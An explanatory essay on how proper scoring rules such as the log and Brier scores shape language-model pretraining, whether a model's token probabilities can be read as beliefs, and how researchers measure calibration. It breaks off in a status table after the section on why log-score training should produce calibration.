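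The Brier scores of the same two tokens are 0.50 and 0.92, for a total of 1.42. Scoring the four reports as a single forecast gives 2(0.4) − 0.30 = 0.50. The difference between 1.42 and 0.50 isn't a constant that one could subtract. Suppose the model were instead certain of "rain" after "light", with its other predictions unchanged. The token-by-token total for "heavy rain" would still be 1.42, because "light" doesn't occur in that text, but the Brier score for the whole report would fall to 0.38. The whole-report score therefore depends partly on the probabilities the model would assign after "light", even when the text is "heavy rain".

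The sum of token-level Brier scores is still strictly proper. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Shao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) gives the argument for any strictly proper rule. After each possible beginning of a text, the expected score for the next token is highest when the model reports the true probabilities. The expected total is a sum of these scores, each weighted by how often that beginning occurs. The weights depend on the source of the texts and the model can't change them, so reporting the true probabilities at every token gives the best total. Multiplying these token probabilities then gives the correct probability for every text.

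The argument holds only if the earlier tokens come from real text, as they do in pretraining. Engineers call this teacher forcing. If training scored a model on continuations of its own writing, its early predictions would affect which later predictions it had to make, and it might improve its score by opening with words that are easy to continue.

Suppose the true frequencies are 60% for "heavy", 70% for "rain" after "heavy" and 40% for "rain" after "light". The model's expected shortfall in log score is 0.020 on the first token and 0.017 on the second. These add up to 0.037, the KL divergence between the true distribution over whole reports and the model's. The expected shortfall in Brier score is 0.032 token by token and 0.012 for the whole report. Both Brier figures would be zero for a perfect model, but they measure an imperfect model's errors differently.

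### What locality saves

A non-local score for a whole text requires the probability of every possible text, just as the Brier score for a whole tournament requires the probability of every possible result. With a vocabulary of V tokens there are V^T texts of length T, so a vocabulary of 100,000 allows 10¹⁰⁰ texts of 20 tokens. Shao and colleagues conclude that the log score is the only strictly proper rule that can be applied to whole sequences.

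The sum of squares in the Brier score equals the average probability of a text that the model itself generates, so one could estimate it by generating a few texts and averaging their probabilities. The estimate wouldn't be much use for training, however. A passage of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.3, has a probability of about 10⁻⁵². If that passage is the right text, it adds only twice its probability to the Brier score, so dividing the probability by 1,000 would lower the Brier score by almost nothing, while the log score would fall by 6.9.

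Locality saves almost no computation at a single token. Softmax divides by a sum over the whole vocabulary, so the network has already calculated every token's probability before scoring. Squaring and summing those probabilities takes very little computation compared with running the network. Other scoring rules are therefore practical at the token level, and Shao and colleagues have used the Brier and spherical scores to train translation and summarisation models.

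### Why a local score changes every probability

Since the log score ignores how a model divides its remaining probability among the other tokens, it is easy to assume that training leaves those probabilities alone. In fact, every update changes all of them, because the tokens share the sum in the softmax function. If token i occurs and the logits are z₁, …, z_V, the loss is

−ln qᵢ = −zᵢ + ln Σₖ exp(zₖ).

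The derivative of the loss with respect to the logit zⱼ is qⱼ − 1 if j is the token that occurred and qⱼ otherwise. Training moves each logit in the opposite direction to its derivative, so it raises the logit of the token i that occurred in proportion to 1 − qᵢ and lowers the logit of every other token j in proportion to qⱼ.

Logits of 1.79, 1.10 and 0 give A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If C occurs, the derivatives are 0.6, 0.3 and −0.9. A step of size 1 changes the logits to 1.19, 0.80 and 0.90, and the probabilities to about 0.41, 0.28 and 0.31. Real training takes far smaller steps and changes the network's parameters rather than the logits, but the same derivatives determine the direction.

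An update can even change a ratio that has no effect on the score. If A occurs instead, B's logit falls by 0.3 and C's by 0.1, so B goes from three times as likely as C to about two and a half times. Later examples in which B occurs push the ratio back up. If token j follows a given context with frequency pⱼ, its average derivative is

qⱼ − pⱼ.

Each example compares the model's forecast with a single token, but averaging over many examples corrects the probability of every token. The corrections stop only when all the model's probabilities match the tokens' frequencies in the training data.

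For a local score s, the derivative of the score with respect to the logit of the token that occurred is qᵢs′(qᵢ)·(1 − qᵢ), where qᵢ is the probability the model gave that token. The factor qᵢs′(qᵢ) is x·s′(x) at x = qᵢ, the quantity that has to be constant in the uniqueness proof. Under the log score it is 1, so the derivative is 1 − qᵢ and doesn't shrink when the model gave the token a low probability.

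The Brier score lacks this protection. When only two tokens are possible and the right one has probability q, the derivative with respect to the right token's logit is 4q(1 − q)² for the Brier score and 1 − q for the log score. The table shows these derivatives, which measure how strongly each score pushes that logit upwards.

| Probability given to the token that occurred | Log score | Brier score |
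|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.036 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.039 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.004 |

When a model gives the right token a probability of 0.001, the Brier score corrects this serious mistake about as weakly as it would correct a nearly perfect forecast. The log score's correction is 250 times as strong. If small steps act directly on the logits and the same token keeps occurring, raising its probability from 0.001 to 0.5 takes about 32 times as many steps under the Brier score as under the log score. The Brier gradient is zero for any completely certain forecast, whether right or wrong.

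An untrained language model has a similar problem, because it spreads its probability thinly over the whole vocabulary. With 32,000 equally likely tokens, the upward push on the right token's logit is almost 1 under the log score, about 0.006 under the spherical score and about 0.00006 under the Brier score. Shao and colleagues found a matching order when they trained models from scratch on two translation datasets and one of news summaries. Models learned fastest with the log score and slowest with the Brier score. They suggest the log score's larger early gradient as one reason and their training settings as another.

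The size of the gradient can't be the whole explanation. Most developers use optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the updates, so a uniformly small gradient need not slow training much. But rescaling doesn't change how much each example contributes relative to the others, so in a batch that mixes confident mistakes with uncertain predictions, the Brier gradient still comes mostly from the uncertain predictions.

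### The optimum of pretraining

The best possible model under the log score gives each token a probability equal to its frequency after the preceding text in the training data. *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (Cen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about whole texts, stating that maximum likelihood training is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence between the model's distribution and the observed distribution of human text.

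Next-token training rewards a model for matching the frequencies of what people write. Suppose that, in a certain kind of document, the words "The capital of Australia is" continue with "Canberra" 85% of the time and "Sydney" 10% of the time. The best model gives "Sydney" 10%, even if everyone who wrote it was wrong. Giving "Canberra" 100% would lower the model's expected score. The score rewards a prediction about documents, which may or may not amount to a belief about Australia.

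In a fixed collection of documents, most long passages occur only once, so whichever token came next has an observed frequency of 100%. A model with unlimited capacity, trained for long enough on the same documents, could reach the lowest possible loss by memorising them. Developers instead want the model to learn the frequencies in the wider body of writing from which the documents came. Training gets closer to these when it uses each document only once, since every update is then based on the model's predictions for text it hasn't seen before. Developers check for memorisation by computing the loss on text they kept out of training.

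The score also does not directly constrain what a model predicts in contexts that never appear in training. Cen and colleagues observe that users almost never enter the exact text of a training context. Two networks could have the same training loss and respond differently to a new question, because how each generalises depends on its architecture and the course of its training. To address this, Cen and colleagues keep the log score but insert synonyms at random into the preceding text, both during training and when the model is writing, so that the model learns to predict from near variants of a passage. They report better predictions on unfamiliar text.

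Even a perfect model has a loss above zero, because text is partly unpredictable. The expected loss is the entropy of the text, −Σ p(x) ln p(x), plus the KL divergence between the true distribution and the model's. In the weather example, the entropy is 1.309 and the divergence 0.037, for a total of 1.346. Nobody knows the entropy of human writing exactly, so a real model's loss doesn't show how far it is from the optimum. A difference in loss between two models on the same text is easier to interpret, because the entropy cancels.

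### When the optimum is out of reach

Every strictly proper scoring rule has the same optimum, so a model that reached it would give the same probabilities under any of them. Real models fall short of the optimum, and the choice of rule affects which errors remain.

Suppose a small network has room to learn only one of two distinctions, each between a pair of contexts, and all four contexts are equally common. In the first pair, a certain token follows 20% of the time in one context and never in the other. In the second pair, a different token follows 65% of the time in one context and 35% in the other. If the network doesn't distinguish the contexts in a pair, its best prediction under any proper rule is the average, which is 10% for the first token and 50% for the second. Learning the first distinction would improve its average log score in those contexts by 0.075, and learning the second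 would improve it by 0.046. For the Brier score, the improvements are 0.020 and 0.045. The log score therefore favours learning when the first token is impossible, and the Brier score favours learning the distinction between 65% and 35%.

The rules also differ in how much they reward a model for getting rare continuations right. Shao and colleagues give an example with 100 possible labels, where one has a target probability of 0.901 and the others have 0.001 each. A model that gives the first label a probability of 1 loses only about 0.01 in expected Brier score and about 0.00005 in expected spherical score, but it loses an infinite amount in expected log score. The spherical score therefore gives a model almost no reward for learning the probabilities of the other 99 labels, which add up to about 10%.

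The log score can be the worse choice when data are limited or faulty. A classical result in its favour is that maximum likelihood makes the most precise use of a large sample when the model family contains the true distribution. But the log score's sensitivity to improbable tokens becomes a weakness if those tokens come from typing errors or garbled web pages. The table shows that a stray token with a probability of 0.001 moves the logits about 250 times as far under the log score as under the Brier score. Cen and colleagues mention several attempts to replace KL divergence with measures less sensitive to small disturbances in the data.

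### Perplexity

Researchers often report the loss as perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 20 means that, on average, the model is as uncertain as if choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. In the weather example, the model's perplexity is 1.96 and the best possible is 1.92. Lower perplexity means a better average log score on the same tokens.

Perplexities are harder to compare between models with different tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens. If two models both give a sentence a log score of −60, but one divides it into 20 tokens and the other into 30, their perplexities are about 20 and 7. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, lists this among the obstacles to using perplexity in regulation, along with differences in training data. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters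 or bytes removes the effect of token length, but the models still have to be scored on the same text.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a shared measure of progress that could inform industry-wide safety standards (*Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026). Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, replied in December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve, but objected that pretraining loss doesn't reflect what models learn from reinforcement learning (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). Faisal reports that in Kaplan's figures, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 149 on a capability index (*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, 2026).

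## Whether the distribution can be read as belief

Under a strictly proper score, a forecaster maximises its expected score only by reporting what it believes. Pretraining maximises a strictly proper score, but it doesn't follow that a pretrained language model's probabilities are its beliefs.

The first premise concerns a forecaster who already believes p, considers the possible reports, and chooses the one with the best expected payment. Herrmann and Levinstein point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2025) that this way of eliciting beliefs doesn't carry over to language models. An experimenter can promise to pay a model according to its Brier score, but the model can't receive the money, and it is unclear whether it would care about money if it could.

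Pretraining adjusts the network's parameters rather than rewarding it for its reports. It never requires the network to hold one distribution and choose whether to report that one or another. In the expected score that training maximises, p stands for the frequencies of tokens in the training data, not for anything the network believes.

A table of word-pair frequencies, made by counting how often each word follows each other word in a library, satisfies the same premises. Among all predictors that use only the previous word, this table has the best possible average log score on that library. If "York" follows "New" 30% of the time, the table gives it a probability of 30%, but nobody would say that the table believes anything.

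None of this shows that language models lack beliefs. Some sceptics argue that a model can't know anything because it only predicts sequences. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system was selected for with how it works. Natural selection favoured reproduction, yet humans came to track the truth about many things because doing so helped them reproduce. A network could likewise come to represent facts because doing so helps it predict text, though the scoring rule doesn't settle whether any particular network does.

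### Three readings of one number

Suppose a model is given the text "Seen from the Moon, the Great Wall of China is" and assigns a probability of 0.7 to "invisible" as the next word and 0.3 to "visible". The 0.7 could be a belief about the text, that "invisible" has a 70% chance of coming next. It could be a belief about the world, that the wall is 70% likely to be invisible from the Moon. Or it could be the belief of the author the model is imitating.

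Pretraining rewards a model's beliefs about what text comes next, which can differ from its beliefs about the world. If 70% of writers complete a sentence truly and 30% falsely, and nothing earlier in the text separates them, the best probability for the true completion is 0.7, which has an average log score of −0.61. A network might have internal states that identify the true completion perfectly, but giving that completion a probability of 0.99 would lower the average score to −1.39. A model that outputs 0.7 may therefore be completely certain which completion is true.

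A formula makes the relation explicit. Let w be the network's confidence that a statement is true, a the chance that a writer makes the statement if it is true, and b the chance if it is false. The best prediction of the text is then

q = wa + (1 − w)b.

With w = 1 and a = 0.7, q is 0.7. If writers are always right, so that a = 1 and b = 0, then q equals w, and an output of 0.7 means real doubt about the wall. Without knowing a and b, we can't recover w from q. The two readings agree when writers are reliable and the preceding text leaves only the fact uncertain, as in an accurate record of last week's weather.

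Context also changes a and b. Suppose half the texts come from reference works that are right about the wall 95% of the time, and half from forum posts that are right 45% of the time. The overall rate is 70%. A heading that identifies the source changes the best prediction to 0.95 or 0.45, even though the heading contains no information about the wall.

The author's belief can differ from both. If every writer is completely sure and 70% of them are right, none of them has a degree of belief of 0.7. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) studies a game of twenty questions in which the model secretly chooses an object and answers questions about it. A human player would be certain which object they had chosen, whereas the model has a distribution over candidates. The paper distinguishes contradictory answers from a subtler failure, in which the answers stay consistent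 but the distribution drifts from the original object to another.

Stated confidence has the same ambiguity. A model that writes "I'm 80% sure" may be predicting what a careful person would write. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (2024), Keeling and Street quote a warning by Stephanie Lin and colleagues that a model could be calibrated "by simply imitating a calibrated individual".

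### From tokens to propositions

Even if every writer told the truth, a model would assign probabilities to strings of tokens, whereas beliefs are about propositions. Asked for the capital of France, a model might give "Paris" 0.45, "It's Paris" 0.45 and "Lyon" 0.10. Adding the first two gives the proposition that Paris is the capital a probability of 0.90. If the actual text is "Paris", the log loss is 0.80, of which 0.11 comes from doubt about the city and 0.69 from the choice between two wordings. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) therefore distinguishes the probability of a phrase from uncertainty about the underlying meaning and from any probability the model writes out as a number.

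Yes-or-no questions look simpler. One could ask "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and take the probability of "Yes" as the model's confidence. Keeling and Street object that "yes", "sure" and "absolutely" also affirm the claim. Adding up all the affirmative answers still gives too low a figure, because some of the probability goes to irrelevant tokens such as "triangle". The natural repair is to ignore those tokens:

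credence = P(assent) / [P(assent) + P(dissent)].

Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) define a language model's credence in a claim as the probability it gives to forms of assent, divided by the total probability it gives to assent and dissent. If a model gives 0.60 to forms of assent, 0.15 to forms of dissent and 0.25 to everything else, its credence is 0.60/0.75, or 0.80.

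Keeling and Street reject the formula because answers such as "probably", "unlikely" and "unsure" also express attitudes to the claim, and there is no obvious way to combine 70% on "Yes" with 12% on "probably". Hofweber and colleagues exclude hedged answers deliberately. They treat "I am quite sure" as a comment on the speaker's own state, and want to test whether such comments match the credence. Excluding hedged answers works only if the model mostly answers yes or no. If a model gives "probably" 0.70, "no" 0.20 and "yes" 0.10, the formula assigns it a credence of one third in a claim it usually calls probable.

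A model can also give the same answer different probabilities when a question is reworded without changing its meaning, for example from "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" to "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?" Any formula that derives belief from one prompt therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of wording.

The output also depends on temperature, the number by which the logits are divided before softmax. Probabilities of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) at a temperature of 1 become about (0.78, 0.20, 0.02) at 0.5. Keeling and Street suggest that a temperature of 1 is the least arbitrary choice, because training typically uses that value.

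### What one observation leaves open

Someone's beliefs about a question include what they would think if their favourite answer turned out to be wrong. In *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness*, Thomas Burns (2025) gives an example of two models that differ in this respect on a question whose right answer is C.

| | A | B | C | D | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
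| Model 1 | 31% | 27% | 40% | 1% | 1% |
| Model 2 | 15% | 5% | 40% | 1% | 39% |

Both models get a log score of −0.92 when C occurs. If we rule out C and rescale the rest, Model 1 gives 52% to A and 45% to B, while Model 2 gives 65% to "I don't know". Because the log score is local, this difference doesn't affect the score when C occurs. Normalisation fixes the total for the other answers at 60%, but how a model divides that 60% affects its score only when one of those answers occurs. If Model 1's probabilities are the true frequencies, it scores 0.64 higher than Model 2 per observation on average, and the whole lead comes from the 60% of cases in which C doesn't occur.

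A non-local score can't extract the missing information from a single observation either, because seeing C is no evidence about how to divide the other 60%. The Brier scores, 0.471 for Model 1 and 0.463 for Model 2, differ slightly because Model 2's probabilities are slightly more concentrated. Burns prefers Model 2, on the grounds that admitting ignorance is safer than favouring wrong answers, and proposes a score that gives Model 1 −0.19 and Model 2 0.12. That score is meant to encourage trustworthy behaviour rather than elicit probabilities.

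How a model divides probability among wrong answers is hardest to interpret when writers agree. If every document that names the capital of Peru says Lima, those documents don't show whether Cusco or Arequipa is the more likely alternative. Training pushes the probabilities of both towards zero, and the ratio between them depends on what the network has learned from other text. If some writers make mistakes, the ratio reflects which mistakes are common. Either way, the ratio need not match how likely each city would be if Lima were ruled out.

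### Whether a text predictor can have beliefs

Hofweber and colleagues deny that pretrained models generally have beliefs, even granting that their internal states represent the world. They argue that truth is the standard of correctness for belief. It is a mistake to believe that you are the head chef of a French restaurant when you aren't, but not to imagine it. The function of a pretrained model's internal states is to help predict text. If a false but simpler picture of the world predicted the text better, those states would still serve their function, so on this account they aren't beliefs.

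One can object to this using Herrmann and Levinstein's comparison with evolution. Selection for reproduction gave humans states that help them because they are accurate, and we call those states beliefs. Some of a network's states may likewise help it predict text because they are accurate. Hofweber and colleagues accept that a true picture will usually predict better, but hold that its truth is still only a means to prediction. The disagreement is over whether truth is a state's standard of correctness whenever the state is useful because it is true.

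Hofweber and colleagues think that later training can supply the missing standard. If human raters reward truthful answers, the network's internal states may acquire the function of being true. Connecting a model to a camera, or pretraining it on text chosen for its truth, might have the same effect. They admit that raters reward the answers they believe, which aren't always true.

This account complicates reading beliefs from token probabilities. Base models generally lack beliefs on this account, even though their probabilities come directly from training on a strictly proper score. Models trained for truthfulness may have beliefs, but preference training also changes their token probabilities to make answers more helpful or concise, so the assent formula may measure a real belief inaccurately.

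Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) raise a more basic objection in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that a model's outputs have literal meaning only if the model has certain kinds of intentions, and that language models can't plausibly have them. If they are right, a model's "Yes" isn't assent to anything, so the assent formula has nothing to measure.

Keeling and Street think that researchers who attribute confidence to models usually mean it literally. They think models may well have credences, or degrees of confidence, but that the evidence is inconclusive. For example, when a model navigates a simulated room, the best explanation might be that it has credences about the room, or that statistical patterns in language happen to be enough for the task.

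### Looking inside the network

Herrmann and Levinstein would look for beliefs in the network's internal states rather than its outputs. A model that gives "invisible" 0.7 might have an internal state marking the claim as true, along with others that track how often writers get it wrong. They propose four criteria for counting such a state as a belief, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

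- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right about settled facts that the model had every chance to learn.
- **Coherence:** it roughly obeys the laws of logic and probability, and doesn't change when the same claim is reworded.
- **Uniformity:** the same method of reading it works across subjects, from cities to arithmetic.
- **Use:** the network relies on it in producing its output.

Researchers look for such states with probes, small models that take a network's internal activations as input and estimate whether the sentence it is processing is true. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on sentences labelled true or false and reported high accuracy. Herrmann and Levinstein noticed that the data contained no negations. When they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France" to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. This happened even when the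 probes had trained on other negated sentences, so they were not detecting truth in general.

Another method, by Collin Burns and colleagues, does without labels. It gives the probe a statement and its negation, and trains it to minimise

(q₁ + q₂ − 1)² + min(q₁, q₂)²,

where q₁ and q₂ are the probe's estimates that each is true. The first term penalises incoherence, and the second stops the probe from answering 0.5 every time. Many properties besides truth would satisfy both terms, including being what most Westerners believe. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, propose training several probes on many logically related claims, which would rule out more of these impostors. They suggest that a model's beliefs, where they exist, arise from a bundle of heuristics that sometimes conflict. If the probes can't be reconciled, the model may have no belief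 about the claim, or the probes may have missed the right heuristics.

A probe can also find information that the network never uses. To test whether the model used such information, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark altered the activations that seemed to encode truth and checked how the model's true-or-false judgements changed. They also found that the direction encoding truth could differ between positively and negatively worded statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein count this as weak evidence against uniformity.

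### Coherence across questions

Softmax makes the probabilities after any one prompt add up to one, but "Yes" to a claim and "Yes" to its negation are answers to different prompts, so their probabilities don't have to add up to one. Suppose 60% of people answer yes when asked whether a claim is true, and 55% answer yes when asked whether it is false. A perfect predictor of their answers would give "Yes" probabilities of 0.60 and 0.55. These are coherent predictions about text, but they add up to more than one, so they can't both be degrees of belief in a coherent view of the world.

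Hess and Levine cite a theorem by Joel Predd and colleagues that, under any continuous, strictly proper score, for every incoherent set of forecasts there is a coherent set that scores better whatever happens. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2025) measures incoherence by the size of this guaranteed improvement in log score. If a model gives an event 0.50 and its negation 0.60, forecasts of 0.45 and 0.55 score about 0.01 better in total whether or not the event happens.

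Paleka and colleagues applied ten such checks to forecasters built on models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The more coherent forecasters tended to have better Brier scores. The correlation was 0.85 on questions from prediction markets, and 0.49 on questions from news articles with a different measure of incoherence. Correcting forecasts to pass one kind of check didn't make them pass others or make them more accurate, so coherence seems to accompany forecasting skill but not cause it.

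Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models about future stock returns, putting each question in a separate session. A Dutch book is a set of bets that makes a profit whatever happens. They measured a model's incoherence by the profit someone could guarantee by betting against its stated probabilities. One model gave 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two adjacent ranges of returns, but 0.8167 to the two ranges combined. Buying a third of a unit of each separate range and selling a third of a unit of the combined range guarantees a profit of about 0.011.

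The average guaranteed profit per unit staked varied a hundredfold, from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, while the models' average squared errors all lay between 0.197 and 0.216. Irrelevant details in the prompt could increase incoherence tenfold. Andrews and Sarkar caution that coherence is a property of responses, which may or may not correspond to beliefs. Coherence also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a forecaster who is certain of one absurd outcome is perfectly coherent.

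Some of the inconsistency comes from asking in separate conversations. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) finds that beliefs elicited this way often fail to add up to one, give a narrower event a higher probability than a broader one that includes it, or change when the same event is described differently. Within a single dialogue, stronger models are mostly coherent, perhaps because their earlier answers are part of the text they continue. They still fail to update accurately on new evidence when they don't reason first.

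A related test measures how a model's predictions change as it reads its own output. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) treats the predictive distribution as the model's internal belief state and cites experiments in which models violated the martingale property. This property requires that, when the order of observations doesn't matter, the average prediction after one more observation equals the current prediction. A violation is evidence against Bayesian learning about, say, a coin, but predicting text well may involve violating the property. People who make up coin tosses tend to alternate between heads and tails too often. If they repeat the last toss only 40% of the time, a model that matches them gives heads a probability of 0.4 after heads, but its average probability of heads one toss later is 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.52.

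### Beliefs as predictors of behaviour

People's beliefs are also incoherent and depend on how one asks. In *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (2026), a blogger named Jessica recounts a speaker giving this reply to an audience member who objected to the word "beliefs" for language models. The reply suggests that perfect coherence is too high a standard for belief, though it doesn't show that models have beliefs. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) similarly separates the laws of probability from the link between belief and action, and notes that a decision maker can truthfully hold beliefs that are not fully consistent.

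Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, test whether attributing beliefs to models helps predict what they do. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a social deduction game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Each case came with 16 prompts, three asking for a probability judgement and 13 for a decision. Their statistical model treats every response as a noisy reading of a single hidden number between 0 and 1. It estimates that number from some of the responses and uses it to predict the rest.

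For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of held-out responses correctly 80% to 95% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Predictions from a single stated probability achieved over 90% of the performance of predictions from all the other responses together. Weaker models were less predictable and more sensitive to framing. Someone who wants to maximise expected value should act once the probability passes one third, whether the prompt states that threshold, offers a bet at two to one, or makes a missed case twice as bad as a false alarm. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to act when the prompt described a bet, but this difference largely disappeared in the strongest models.

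On an interpretationist view of belief, which Smolin and Wilder discuss without endorsing, a system has beliefs if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming it is rational. Their results support attributing beliefs to capable models in this sense. However, a simple program that calculated a risk score and compared it with the stated threshold would also meet this standard. Someone who requires more of belief, such as the internal representation Herrmann and Levinstein require, could accept all the results and still doubt that the models have beliefs.

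The experiment also gives a reason to doubt that a model has one belief about each question. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, then asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers about a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Each model's parameters stayed the same, so beliefs in this behavioural sense depend partly on the particular conversation. They are also inferred from stated numbers and decisions, and needn't match the probabilities that the output layer gives to the words of an answer.

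## Measuring a base model's uncertainty

If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.45 and "It's Paris" 0.45, neither number is obviously its confidence that the answer is Paris. Researchers measure confidence using the token probability of an answer letter, the share of repeated answers that agree, or a percentage the model writes out. These methods can give different figures for the same model and question. Researchers can check each method's figures for calibration against an answer key, whether or not the model has beliefs.

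### Three ways to get a confidence

Multiple-choice questions need the least work. The evaluator lists the options as A to D, ends the prompt where the answer letter should come, and reads the probability of each letter. Some probability always goes to other tokens, so the evaluator divides each letter's probability by the total for all four. If a model gives the letters 0.36, 0.12, 0.08 and 0.04, its confidence in A is 0.36/0.60, or 0.60. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, tried four prompts on each model and kept the one that put the most probability on the letters. A low total suggests that the model isn't continuing the text as a multiple-choice answer.

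This method measures confidence in a letter from a fixed list. Models tend to favour certain positions in the list, so moving an answer from A to D can change its probability. Averaging over several orders of the options reduces the effect. The list also provides information, since picking a chemist's name out of four is easier than recalling it. Questions that take several steps are harder because the model has to produce the letter immediately. Müller and colleagues found much higher calibration error on maths word problems and expert-level science questions than on factual recall.

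For open questions, the evaluator can ask the same question many times, group the answers by meaning, and take the largest group's share of the answers as the semantic confidence. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sample 50 answers per question at a temperature of 1. For mathematics, a program extracts the final answers and compares them. For trivia, another language model shortens each reply to its core answer and judges which answers mean the same, so that "Seattle" and "Seattle, WA" count together.

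Semantic confidence measures how consistently a model answers, so a model that repeats a popular misconception every time gets a confidence of 1. The result also depends on how the answers are grouped. If the judge fails to merge two wordings of one answer, the model looks less confident than it is. The main practical drawback is that the model has to generate 50 answers to every question.

To measure stated confidence, the evaluator asks the model, after it answers, for the probability that its answer is right. This takes little compute and works with any model that can follow the request, though a base model usually needs a few examples in the prompt first. The method measures which number the model writes, and models use few numbers. Müller and colleagues found that most replies came from a small set of high values, which bore no relation to accuracy in instruction-tuned models (models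 trained further to follow instructions). OpenAI's gpt-oss reasoning models did somewhat better on hard science questions. A single reply also doesn't show the model's uncertainty about the number itself. If a model would write "90%" six times in ten and "50%" otherwise, its stated confidence averages 74%, but any single reply gives only 90% or 50%.

In a hybrid method called P(True), the researcher shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is (A) true or (B) false, and uses the probability of the token A as the measure of confidence. This avoids the round numbers but brings back the problems with answer letters.

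### A worked example

Suppose an evaluator asks a model 50 times which planet in the solar system has the shortest day, and gets these replies.

| Reply | Times given | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "Jupiter" | 18 | Jupiter |
| "It's Jupiter" | 10 | Jupiter |
| "Jupiter has the shortest day" | 7 | Jupiter |
| "Saturn" | 9 | Saturn |
| "Earth" | 4 | Earth |
| "Mars" | 2 | Mars |

The most common wording accounts for only 36% of the replies, but 35 of the 50 mean Jupiter, so the semantic confidence is 0.70. Jupiter is right, so the evaluator records a confidence of 0.70 and an accuracy of 1. A single question can't show whether 0.70 was the right confidence. A model with a confidence of about 0.70 on each of 400 questions is calibrated at that level if its most common answer is right on about 280 of them. If it is right on only 240, the model is overconfident by ten percentage points.

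Fifty replies give only an estimate. If the model's true probability of a Jupiter answer is 0.70, the share in 50 replies has a standard error of about 0.065. Small samples also push the estimate upwards, because the evaluator picks the largest group. Suppose a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, and each is right half the time. The larger group will contain 56% of the replies on average with 50 samples and 62% with ten, so a perfectly calibrated model would look overconfident.

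The sampling temperature also affects the measured confidence. If each planet's name were a single token, sampling at a temperature of 0.5 instead of 1 would raise the confidence in Jupiter from 0.70 to about 0.92, with no change to the model. Many applications use low temperatures to get more reliable text, so an evaluator can't simply reuse their settings.

Semantic confidence is compared with the accuracy of the model's most common answer. Suppose that, for every question, 60% of a model's replies are correct and the rest are spread over many wrong answers. Its most common answer is always right, so a confidence of 0.60 counts as badly underconfident, even though 0.60 is exactly the chance that any one reply is correct. For someone who will use only one reply, the accuracy of single replies is the better comparison.

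### Why log-score training should produce calibration

The overconfident model is right on only 60% of the questions where its confidence is 0.70. Its log score on these questions would improve if we multiplied the probability of every wording of its top answer by 6/7 and the probability of every other reply by 4/3, which would lower the top answer from 0.70 to 0.60. The score would fall by 0.154 on the 60% of questions the model gets right and rise by 0.288 on the other 40%, an average gain of 0.023. Training that improves the log score should already have found such a simple correction.

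Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, put this argument in terms of a derivative. Take a set A of texts, to which the model gives a total probability of p̂(A), and let p(A) be the share of real texts that belong to it. Multiply the model's probability for each text in A by s, then rescale all probabilities to add up to one. The expected log loss changes by

ln(1 − p̂(A) + s·p̂(A)) − p(A) ln s.

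At s = 1 the derivative of this expression is p̂(A) − p(A). If the two probabilities differ, some other value of s gives a lower loss. Kalai and colleagues apply this result to the set of texts whose probability exceeds a threshold, and call the size of the difference δ. They assume that a language model is flexible enough to approximate the rescaling and that training finds it, so δ should be small after pretraining. This is a weak form of calibration because it compares only two totals at a single threshold, and even a model that gives every possible text the same probability meets this standard.

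Nakkiran and colleagues prove a version that covers every level of confidence. They consider changes that multiply the probability of every reply in the model's largest group by eᵗ and then rescale, where t can depend on the model's confidence c. A model is locally loss-optimal if no such change lowers its average loss. They show that a model is locally loss-optimal exactly when its semantic confidence is calibrated.

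The proof starts from the loss on a question with confidence c. The change adds ln(1 − c + c·eᵗ) to this loss, and subtracts t if the right answer is in the largest group. At t = 0, the derivative of the average loss over all questions with confidence c is c minus the accuracy on those questions. If confidence and accuracy differ, a small t with the right sign lowers the average loss. If they are equal, no t can lower it, because the average loss is convex in t. The theorem holds for any way of grouping the answers.

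It doesn't show that any real model is locally loss-optimal. That takes further steps, which have less support.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Calibration over groups of answers is equivalent to local loss optimality | Proved |
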